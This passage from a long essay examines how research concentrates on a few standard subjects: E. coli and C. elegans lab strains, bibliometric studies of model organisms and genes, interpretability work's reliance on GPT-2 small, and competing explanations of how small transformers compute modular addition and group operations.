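Browning and colleagues think that microbiologists also selected some changes by picking the bacteria that were easiest to study. One mutation in EMG2 leaves the bacteria permanently ready to pass on genes by mating, which made mating easier to investigate. The researchers conclude that these choices "inadvertently biased" the understanding of *E. coli*, though they add that some of the mutations may not have arisen in the laboratory. The bias is serious for anyone studying infection, the gut or the exact rate at which a gene works. It has little effect on the *lac* model, because other strains have the same repressor and operator.

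### Brenner's worm

By the early 1960s, Sydney Brenner, who had helped work out the genetic code by collecting mutants, wanted to study the nervous system the same way. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes his search for a suitable animal. The animal had to breed fast, behave in ways worth studying, and be small enough for an electron microscope, the only instrument that could show every connection between its neurons. The fruit fly had good genetics, but Brenner thought its 100,000 or so neurons were too many.

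Brenner read through the zoological literature and collected tiny invertebrates, some of them from ponds. His technician Nichol Thomson cut them into very thin sections to see whether the nerve connections were visible. The first *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm one millimetre long, gave poor images. It was a dauer larva, a dormant form with a tough skin. Brenner asked Thomson to try again with an adult, and the nervous system was clearly visible.

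The worm had other advantages. It goes from egg to adult in about three and a half days and lives on a dish of bacteria. Most individuals are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, so a single mutant can start a uniform stock. Brenner chose the worm more deliberately than Morgan had chosen the fly. In his Nobel lecture, Brenner called choosing the right organism as important as finding the right problem. *Caenorhabditis elegans and Drosophila melanogaster as Model Organisms in Biofactor Research* (Lüersen, Roeder and Rimbach, 2026) repeats the remark.

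### The cell lineage, cell death and RNA interference

In the 1970s John Sulston, in Brenner's group, found that he could watch cells divide inside a living worm. By the early 1980s he, Robert Horvitz, Judith Kimble and others had recorded every division from the egg to the adult. The divisions follow almost the same pattern in every worm, and the adult hermaphrodite always has 959 cells, not counting eggs and sperm. Sulston also killed single cells with a laser to see whether their neighbours would develop differently. Most did not, but a few did, so what a worm cell becomes depends on both its ancestry and signals from nearby cells, as in other animals.

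The lineage also showed that 131 cells die during development, the same ones in every worm. Because researchers knew which cells should die and when, they could look for mutants in which those cells survived. This led them to genes such as *ced-3* and *ced-4*, which are necessary for the deaths. Humans have related genes, and the human gene *BCL2*, which protects cells from death, saved some cells that would otherwise have died when researchers put it into worms. The mechanism therefore carried over to humans, but the fixed lineage that revealed it did not, because human bodies have no set number of cells.

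The discovery of RNA interference began with an unexpected result in a control experiment. In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues injected worms with RNA complementary to the messenger RNA of a gene called *par-1*, expecting it to attach to the messenger and silence the gene. This worked in about half of the animals. As a control they injected the opposite strand, which should have had no effect, but it worked just as well. *The controls that got out of control* notes that they published the result although they could not explain it. Andrew Fire suspected that both preparations contained a little double-stranded RNA, and in 1998 he and Craig Mello showed that double-stranded RNA was responsible for the silencing.

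Other researchers soon found RNA interference in plants, insects and mammals. It explained some older puzzles, such as why adding extra copies of a gene to some plants had turned the gene off. But baker's yeast does not have it, as *RNA Interference in Insects* reports. The features that make silencing so easy in *C. elegans* are also largely absent in other species, including closely related worms, according to *Transfer and functional consequences of dietary microRNAs in vertebrates*, which counts this among the obstacles to using the method in medicine. Even some wild strains of *C. elegans* lack the active interference pathway of the standard strain (Frézal and Félix, 2015, *C. elegans outside the Petri dish*), a difference Brenner could not have known about when he picked that strain.

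### The wiring diagram and the behaviour it did not predict

Neurons communicate mainly at synapses. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that excites or inhibits the next. At a gap junction, electric current passes directly between them. John White joined Brenner's group in 1969 to map every synapse in the worm by computer, but the machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory. So Eileen Southgate, a technician, traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens through thousands of printed images. No set of images covered a whole worm, so the group combined images from several worms, which were similar enough to match cell by cell.

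The map of the C. elegans nervous system appeared in 1986, after 15 years of work. It covered all 302 neurons of the hermaphrodite, with about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions. When biologists later made individual neurons glow in living worms, they found only one tracing error.

For simple behaviour, the map did what Brenner had hoped. A worm backs away when something touches its head and moves forward when something touches its tail. Sulston and Martin Chalfie used the map to guess which neurons were responsible, killed them with a laser and found that the response disappeared. But the map showed no such clear circuits in the head, which controls most behaviour. Neurons there have so many cross-connections that almost any one can reach any other in a few steps.

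The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder examined the problem in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013). By then biologists knew what most of the worm's neurons did, but not what most of the connections did. Even in the touch circuit, the most numerous connections were not the most important. The touch neurons in the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, but only one of those classes is essential for the response, and it receives just four of the synapses.

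Bargmann and Marder gave several reasons why the wiring diagram alone is not enough to predict what the worm will do. Electron microscope images do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, or how a neuron's activity changes over time, and neurons with the same connections can behave differently. Many neurons also influence each other by several routes at once, sometimes with opposite effects. For example, the chemical synapses of a sensory neuron called ADL make worms avoid a certain scent, while its gap junctions encourage them to gather. Neurons also release neuromodulators, substances that drift beyond the synapse and strengthen or silence connections elsewhere. The worm has more than 100 neuropeptides, which are just one type of neuromodulator, and the diagram does not show their targets.

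The same difficulties arise outside the worm, in a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls a crab's stomach, where researchers had recorded electrical activity for decades. Bargmann and Marder concluded that nothing could replace measuring activity directly.

*Structure, function and dynamics of the C. elegans nervous system* describes a project that used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, for more than 10,000 pairs. Francesco Randi and colleagues published the full results in *Nature* in 2023. The measured signals differed from the predictions of models based on the worm's anatomy, partly because neurons also send signals outside synapses, some of which travel in under a second. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, another group presented a draft map of possible neuropeptide signals and found a dense network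 with no single centre.

Brenner wanted the wiring diagram as a necessary part of the explanation of behaviour, but he never claimed it would be enough. In 1973 he wrote that behaviour is very remote from the elementary actions of genes. Emmons disputes the idea that anatomy is uninformative. His group mapped the neurons that male worms use in mating, measured the size of each connection and identified working sub-circuits from the structure alone. The original map may therefore have left out some useful anatomy as well as the chemistry.

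### A worm adapted to the dish

Most of this work used one strain, N2, which descends from worms collected in Bristol around 1951. Worms survive freezing, which flies generally do not, but nobody froze N2 until 1969, after at least hundreds of generations in laboratories. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* reports that N2 carries versions of three genes, *npr-1*, *glb-5* and *nath-10*, that researchers have not found in any of the more than 200 wild strains sequenced. N2 worms have more offspring over their lifetimes than wild worms, tolerate alcohol less well and are less likely to gather in groups.

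Many wild worms feed in clumps, but worms of the N2 laboratory strain feed alone. In 1998 Bargmann and Mario de Bono traced this difference to the gene *npr-1* and described it as natural variation, but in 2009 a team that included Bargmann found that the N2 version had arisen in the laboratory. The gene codes for a receptor that quiets a neuron called RMG, which shuts down the gap-junction circuit that draws worms together. Bargmann and Marder used it as an example of how neuromodulators reshape a circuit. The mechanism is real, but its strength in N2 is a result of living on agar in the laboratory.

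The gene versions that led laboratory worms to feed alone probably spread because of some other effect, perhaps on how quickly the worms mature. In *Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2018) changed the conditions so that worms with the old and new versions behaved alike, and the new versions kept their advantage.

These mutations can also mislead researchers who try to avoid the problem. To find genes behind natural differences, researchers often cross N2 with a wild strain from Hawaii and see which stretches of DNA go with which traits. *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant* warns that such a cross may turn up genes that changed in the laboratory. This is especially likely if they measure growth or reproduction in the same conditions that favoured those changes.

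### The eLife series on natural history

In 2015 the journal *eLife* began asking biologists to describe how standard organisms live in the wild. Alfred and Baldwin opened the series with *New opportunities at the wild frontier* (2015), arguing that some "supermodel organisms" do not represent their nearest relatives or even their own species. Laboratory zebrafish, for example, have only a fraction of the genetic diversity of wild ones.

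Their more interesting argument is that biologists' preference for fast-breeding species makes it hard to study how organisms adapt to predators, competitors and bad conditions. Fast breeders often live by finding a rich patch of food, multiplying and moving on, so they tend to escape these pressures, while slower species have to adapt to them. Thale cress, the standard laboratory plant, has no partnership with the soil fungi that most land plants depend on. It also mostly fertilises itself, so its flowers are of little use for studying pollination.

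Alfred and Baldwin wanted biologists to keep using these species, and expected knowledge of wild relatives to make them more useful. For example, researchers looking for wild *C. elegans* had already found the Orsay virus, which infects the worm, and used it to show that RNA interference defends worms against viruses. Until then, biologists had mostly studied RNA interference by adding artificial RNA.

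### Benefits and distortions

Both organisms gave biologists methods as well as findings. *E. coli* supplied much of the early technology for copying and moving genes, and *C. elegans* was the first multicellular organism to have its genome sequenced. In 1994 Chalfie used a jellyfish gene for a glowing protein to light up chosen cells in living worms, and biologists in other fields soon asked him for the gene. The worm researchers also shared mutants and data before publication, as Morgan's group had done with flies. Sulston later got the human genome project to adopt the same practice.

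One standard organism could also influence work on another. Laboratory worms eat *E. coli*. Researchers chose this food because many laboratories already had it, not because wild worms were known to eat it, according to Frézal and Félix. In 2015, a large proportion of the worm's genes still had no known effect when mutated. Some of these genes may matter only with foods, parasites or seasons that laboratory worms don't encounter.

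Changes in K-12 and N2 are fairly easy to correct once someone looks for them, because researchers can sequence a strain and compare it with wild ones. Questions that nobody asked are harder to notice. Emmons recounts that when Horvitz proposed studying learning and memory in Brenner's laboratory, Brenner replied that he did not think worms learned or remembered anything. Horvitz worked on the cell lineage instead, and in 2002 he shared a Nobel Prize with Brenner and Sulston for the research on cell death that came out of it. Worms do learn, and when they lose track of their food, they return to the temperature and saltiness at which they last found it.

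## Counts of which organisms and which models researchers study

The histories of the fly, the bacterium and the worm explain how single species became standard, but measuring how much of biology came to depend on them requires counting papers. Counts can show that research has concentrated on a few cases, but not why it did, or whether researchers would have learned more by studying a wider range, since nobody can count the discoveries that a different choice would have produced.

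### Model organisms in biology journals

Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014), in *Publication trends in model organism research*, examined papers published in the journal *Genetics* since 1960 and found that the number on species other than model organisms fell sharply. According to Martín-Villuendas's summary of their figures in *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* (2026), model organisms' share of articles rose from about half in the 1960s and 1970s to about 75% from 1990. But Dietrich and colleagues found no fall in the overall diversity of species, so geneticists apparently kept studying as wide a range of organisms as before but published fewer papers on the less popular ones.

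More research on the fruit fly probably did not cause the rise. In *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016) searched the titles and abstracts of the journal's papers since 1916 and found that use of *Drosophila* was stable throughout the century. Both studies cover one journal, and biologists working on unusual species may have started publishing elsewhere.

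Martín-Villuendas believes that the dominance of model organisms has narrowed biology, but he bases his argument on a case rather than on the counts. He says that biologists who study epigenetic inheritance, in which changes in gene activity pass to offspring without changes in the DNA sequence, have concentrated on changes carried by egg and sperm and neglected other routes.

### The NIH list

In 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, published a list of thirteen favoured model organisms, including the mouse, the fruit fly and *C. elegans*. According to Martín-Villuendas, the list was meant to guide funding priorities and help researchers exchange data, strains and methods. An official list tied to research funding is an obvious possible cause of the concentration of research on a few organisms.

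The evidence against this is fairly good. Dietrich and colleagues found that being on the list did not guarantee a rise in publications. *Model organism databases* names four organisms in their study with roughly constant publication rates: baker's yeast, fission yeast, the mould *Neurospora* and the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. The rate for fission yeast is about 500 papers a year, but each paper now contains more information about genes than papers did when a typical one described a single gene. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the successful organisms had well-developed experimental systems and well-organised communities that exchanged materials, much as Kohler found for the fly.

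In *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, Farris (2020) compared the timing of grants and papers in American research on neuroscience and animal behaviour, separating four animals whose genes biologists could readily alter (the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly and *C. elegans*) from all other species. In 1997 American researchers published 53 papers on *Drosophila* in this field and 28 on all other insects. By 2017 the figures were 106 and 16, and the fly's share of insect papers had risen from 65% to 87%. The number of zebrafish papers also rose, while the number on other fish fell.

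These trends began before the NIH published its list. The rat, the chicken and the African clawed frog were also on the list, but biologists had no comparable genetic tools for them, and papers on all three declined. Farris concludes that researchers, or perhaps journal editors and reviewers, started the shift because of the new tools, and that funders later reinforced it.

Two features of the data weaken this conclusion a little. Farris counted papers on the listed species only if the title named the animal, and *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species* found that at least half of titles do not. A check of mouse papers from three different years found a similar error rate each time, so the trend is probably sound even though the totals are too low. More seriously, papers on other insects and other fish did not decline significantly outside the United States.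 Foreign laboratories also had access to genetic tools, so something specific to American science, possibly its funding, must also have mattered.

The four animals' share of the US National Science Foundation's neuroscience and behaviour awards rose from 17% in 1997 to almost 28% in 2017, although the number of awards for work on them did not increase. Their share grew because the programme shrank from 200 awards to 70, and work on other species accounted for most of the decline.

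*The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017) reports that the species in NIH-funded work may be considerably less diverse than those in biomedical science generally. This would be consistent with funding influencing which species researchers study, though an agency that pays for medical research would attract many projects on mice even without a list of model organisms.

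### Why a minority of genes gets most of the papers

Research on human genes is just as uneven. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that the 16% of genes with a publication by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

To find out why, they collected 430 properties of each of 12,948 genes, such as its length and how much RNA various tissues make from it. They then trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers about each gene and tested it on genes left out of the training. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one and 0 when the two are unrelated.

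| Information used for the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 430 properties of the gene | 0.64 |
| The same, plus the year of the first paper on the gene | 0.75 |
| The same 430, plus the years of the first papers on related genes in model organisms | 0.81 |
| The same 430, plus the number of papers on those related genes | 0.87 |

Fifteen of the properties did almost as well as all 430, with a correlation of 0.61. Scientists had already suspected that all fifteen affect how easily they could study a gene with older methods. For example, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to detect. Ease of study explains a good deal, but early attention also seems to matter. In families of closely related genes, the first-numbered member tends to have more papers than the second, despite their chemical similarity.

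Stoeger and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that work on model organisms drives work on human genes. This is plausible, and papers that first report a human gene cite studies of animal genes unusually often. But a gene that is easy to study in a mouse is often easy to study in a human cell too, so some of the correlation would exist even if neither group of researchers read the other's papers.

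A gene's importance only partly explains how much researchers study it. The most studied genes are three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of medical or biological importance, but they receive about thirteen times the attention.

Modern experiments can measure thousands of genes at once, which removes the old problem of detection, but researchers still concentrate on well-known genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that neglected genes often turn up as hits in such experiments, and that researchers drop them when they summarise and write up the results. Researchers seem to be keeping a habit after its original reason has gone, but practical limits may also contribute, because the next experiment on a gene may need antibodies and other materials that suppliers sell mainly for well-known genes.

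### The survey of 184 interpretability papers

Interpretability is too young for counts of this length. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) made the most useful one in *NNsight and NDIF*, starting with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field. They removed surveys, tutorials, papers with no experiments on models and everything from before 2019. They also removed papers that dealt only with closed models (whose weights are secret), custom-built models or networks other than transformers.

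That left 184 papers on the insides of open models. For each paper they noted the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Where a model had no published score, they estimated one from models of similar size. Among papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored 40% or higher, although much better open models existed. In 2019–20 the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

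The figure of 60.6% is not the share of papers on GPT-2 small. Pythia 6.9B, an open model more than fifty times its size, also scores below 40%. The way Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues chose the papers matters as well:

- Excluding custom-built models removed toy models such as the modular-addition network, so the field did more work on tiny networks than the survey suggests.
- Excluding closed models removed Anthropic's work on the insides of Claude, which was among the largest-scale interpretability research of the time.
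- A paper that used both GPT-2 small and a much larger model counts only under the larger one.
- Every paper was there because one survey had cited it, which probably favours well-known work, and the sample ends in 2024.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering difficulties may explain part of the gap, but they do not estimate how much of it comes from hardware and how much from habit. Hardware is a good explanation for why so little work is done on the very largest models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, so researchers must spread it across several machines and make their own code work with that setup.

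Limited computing power is a weaker explanation for work on models that score below 40%. Since September 2023, researchers have been able to download Mistral 7B, which scores about 60% and runs on a single good graphics card. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a machine with high-end processors. A batch of 32 prompts took about 0.07 seconds in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and 0.34 seconds in Llama 3.1 8B. Both are fast enough that researchers with such a machine don't need to choose the older model for its speed.

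Many students have no such machine, and some experiments in papers from late 2023 must have begun before Mistral 7B existed. Still, hardware probably does not account for the whole 60.6%. Estimating the rest would require asking researchers what equipment they had when they chose their models.

### GPT-2 small in 2025 and 2026

We found no comparable count of interpretability papers from 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most findings from the 2025 conference rest on one model and one dataset, though a few involve many more, up to 19 models. The catalogue is not limited to interpretability, and these figures don't show whether papers concentrate on the same models, since each paper could use a different one. Access to models does matter, because almost none of the findings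 about closed models came from experiments that intervened on the model, while such experiments were more common for open models.

Sharkey and colleagues judged in January 2025 that the vast majority of mechanistic work had covered three families of models: convolutional image networks, BERT-based text models, and GPT-based text models. This is an expert opinion rather than a count, and each family contains many separately trained networks. Research on a narrow range of models can still use many methods. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) counted more than 80 specific methods in 140 mechanistic papers on how language models handle syntax.

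Individual papers from 2026 show that researchers still use GPT-2 small, but not how often. In May, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used it to study failures at indirect object identification. The model failed on 93.3% of prompts in which the object handed over was "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others. In November, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) used the same model and task, along with five more copies that Stanford researchers had trained from different seeds. Outside interpretability, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares the role of GPT-2 small in its field to that of white mice in biology.

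In other papers, GPT-2 has become one model among several. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) included GPT-2 small among the seven models in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, but ran their main tests on three larger models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

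The tasks in those main tests are more revealing than the models. Researchers had already studied two of the six in GPT-2 small: indirect object identification and deciding whether one number is greater than another. Low cost alone would not explain why researchers bring old tasks to a bigger model. Reusing an established task makes results easier to compare, but only because other people used it first.

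### Libraries, released autoencoders and courses

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their experiment on a laptop, and the 300 prompts took about ten minutes. They could do this partly because GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters and partly because others had already built most of what they needed.

They loaded the model through TransformerLens, the library that Nanda began as EasyTransformer. It converts transformers to a standard format and names each internal value, so a researcher can read or change the input to layer 8, for example, by using its name. They also used sparse autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had trained on GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features at each of twelve positions in the network. The website Neuronpedia has an automatically written description of every feature. Otherwise, they would have had to train an autoencoder and work out what its features meant before starting.

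The existing materials also affected what they studied. One of their two reasons for choosing layer 8 was that its features were among the most thoroughly catalogued on Neuronpedia. This is a small decision, but it is direct evidence that earlier work influenced later work, which a publication count cannot provide.

GPT-2 small is no longer the only model with published autoencoders. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for every layer of its Gemma 2 models, and later Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Llama Scope does the same for Llama 3.1 8B. All seven models in the study by Ma and colleagues had published autoencoders. Researchers who cannot afford to train new ones can now choose among several models, but the options are still few and are determined by whoever paid for the training.

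Shared software can make it easier for researchers to switch from a standard model as well as to keep using it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used TransformerLens to repeat an earlier study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and then to run the same experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

Courses and training programmes may also cause concentration, though the evidence is thinner. Calvin University's reading list included the indirect object paper, and *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) cites a 2023 paper from a hackathon, a short research contest, on how GPT-2 small predicts "he" or "she". Exercises like these give newcomers working code and a result to check it against, so the same model is the easiest place to start a first project. Courses can change, however. ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, now has a tutorial on NNsight, the software that Fiotto-Kaufman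 and colleagues built for experiments on much larger models.

NNsight lets researchers write an experiment on an ordinary computer and send it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded and returns the results. In its developers' tests, activation patching ran faster through the service than on a dedicated machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Early users tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than 3,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. If limited hardware was the main reason researchers studied small models, a repeat of the 2024 survey should show that those with access to the service have moved to larger ones.

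## The modular addition network and its competing explanations

Several teams have reverse-engineered the modular addition network or close variants of it and disagreed about how it works, so its history shows more closely what happens when researchers keep returning to one case. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7.

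There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such questions. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them and kept the rest to test it. The network receives the numbers as 113 different symbols, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. During training it learns an embedding for each symbol, which is a vector of 128 values. For each question it outputs a score for every possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is its prediction.

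Early in training, the network gets all the training questions right and most of the unseen ones wrong, so it has memorised answers without learning a general rule. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions climbs to almost 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this late jump from memorising to generalising, which researchers call grokking, in 2022. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether this sudden change in behaviour had a gradual cause inside the network.

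### The trigonometric algorithm

Remainders behave like hours on a clock: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on several clocks, each with 113 positions. On the clock with frequency k, each number sits k positions further round than the one before, so the number a has the angle 2πka/113. Writing w for 2πk/113, the algorithm runs as follows:

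1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
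   This step needs no further multiplication of inputs, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c and the weights can store them.
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies. The total is the score for c.

On the clock with k = 14, a = 100 sits at position 14 × 100 = 1,400, which is position 44 after twelve full turns, and b = 20 sits at position 54. Adding the angles gives position 98, the position of 7, since 14 × 7 = 98. For c = 7, a+b−c is 113, so at every frequency the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1, the largest possible value.

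One frequency would be enough if the network could compare scores with perfect precision. But with k = 1, the wrong answer 8 scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answer comes close. With k = 14, the number 15 lands next to 7 and also scores 0.998. Using several frequencies solves the problem, because a wrong answer that is close on one clock is usually far away on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five:

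| Frequency k | Score for 7 (correct) | Score for 8 | Score for 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 2.6 |

The table gives every frequency equal weight, but the real network weights them only roughly equally. With equal weights, 23 and 104 are the two highest-scoring wrong answers, and 23 scores only about half as high as the correct answer, 7.

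### Evidence for the algorithm, and for how grokking happens

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the network's weights. Only six frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. In the most direct test, removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network considerably worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%.

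The team also used these results to track the network during training, measuring how well it did with only the five frequencies and how well it did on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. It then gradually built up the trigonometric circuit until about pass 9,400, although its performance on unseen questions hardly changed. Training included weight decay, a penalty that constantly shrinks the weights, and the trigonometric circuit needs smaller weights than memorised answers do. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen questions jumped.

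The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar form of regularization, and with enough training data they generalized without a delay. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their method took a lot of manual work, that its measures applied only to this kind of network and task, and that it could not predict when grokking would occur.

### The clock and the pizza

The second step of the algorithm requires the network to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this, but ordinary neurons cannot do it easily. To find out what happens when attention cannot help, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one transformer with normal attention and one whose attention always gave every position the same weight. Both learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59, and both arranged the numbers in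 circles.

Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm of Nanda's team the Clock, and concluded that the network with fixed attention used a different one, which they called the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between a and b on the circle, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on a+b, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can find the answer by working out which line, or thin pizza slice, the midpoint is in. Its score for c is roughly

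|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first lowers the network's confidence when a and b are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the fixed-attention network down to one circle. It then answered only 32.8% of questions correctly and failed at particular values of a−b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. As they gradually strengthened attention in other networks, the measurements switched from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern.

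A less famous but possibly more important result from the same experiments is that only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that counted as circular. Among deeper transformers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study, so both named algorithms mainly describe the networks with circular embeddings.

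Researchers have since challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately one wave in a plus one wave in b. If the two waves are aligned, a group of such neurons receives the same information as the Pizza's midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, checked hundreds of networks for this alignment and found it with both fixed and normal attention. They also examined a network that Zhong's team had published as an example of the Clock, and found that its neurons had the Pizza's flat disc pattern, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but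 does not arise naturally.

That conclusion contradicts Zhong's team about what the neurons receive in a network with normal attention. Examining the neurons directly gives stronger evidence, because Zhong and colleagues inferred the algorithm mainly from output scores and how they respond to small changes in the embeddings. But the two newer studies share their lead authors, so they are not independent confirmations.

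McCracken and colleagues also describe Clock and Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same general plan. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the number with the most support across all the sets. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem: if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the answer clearly from the other candidates grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, the number one divides by, which explains why a network needs only a few. To predict which questions will be hard for a particular network, one also needs the midpoint formula.

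Later researchers kept the sines and cosines, the small set of frequencies and the final comparison with c in their explanations. They mainly revised the explanation of the middle step, where the network combines a with b.

### From addition to permutations

Addition with remainders is an example of a group, a set of things that combine in pairs according to certain rules. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used groups to test whether networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar mechanisms.

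"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed that a network trained to combine rearrangements represents each one by a matrix, a grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The network then compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For addition with remainders, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of this method.

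A group usually has several suitable families of matrices, called representations, much as addition has several frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination, and trained another 50 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. They reported that all the networks they analysed in the seven groups used the matrix algorithm, but that the representations, and the number of them, varied with the seed. Some general principles might therefore hold across networks even though the details differ.

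The earlier result clearly influenced Chughtai and colleagues, who generalised its algorithm, largely followed its four lines of evidence and reused its measures of progress during training. They chose small networks because these take few resources to study, but that doesn't explain why they looked for this kind of solution. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original study, so they were well placed to extend it and perhaps inclined to find a similar result.

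Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found that most neurons helped to compute whether the combined rearrangement had a simple property, such as moving object 1 to position 5. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

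Such a neuron can work by cancellation. The combined rearrangement takes object 1 to position 5 only if one rearrangement moves it to a middle position and the other moves the object there to position 5. The network gives each middle position a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the neuron adds the number from one rearrangement to the negative of the number from the other. The total is zero only when the middle positions match. Checking all 25 pairs of object and final position in this way identifies any rearrangement of five objects. The sets of rearrangements that the neurons distinguish are called cosets.

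A standard neuron outputs zero for any negative total, so on this account it misses half of the cases in which the positions do not match. The account therefore predicts that replacing that rule with the absolute value should improve the network, even though the network never trained that way. When the researchers tried this, the average error over 128 networks, measured by the loss used in training, fell from about 2 in a million to less than one in a trillion. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. Stander and colleagues were still cautious, writing that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

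Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that Chughtai's team and Stander's team had both seen real patterns in the weights. In their account, a neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors, and each matrix only reorders the set. For rearrangements of five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which change places just as the objects do. Weights built this way show both patterns. This also explained the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare one needs at least 100.

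Their test was stricter than those before it. If researchers understand a network, Wu and colleagues reasoned, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They turned explanations into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran them on 100 networks:

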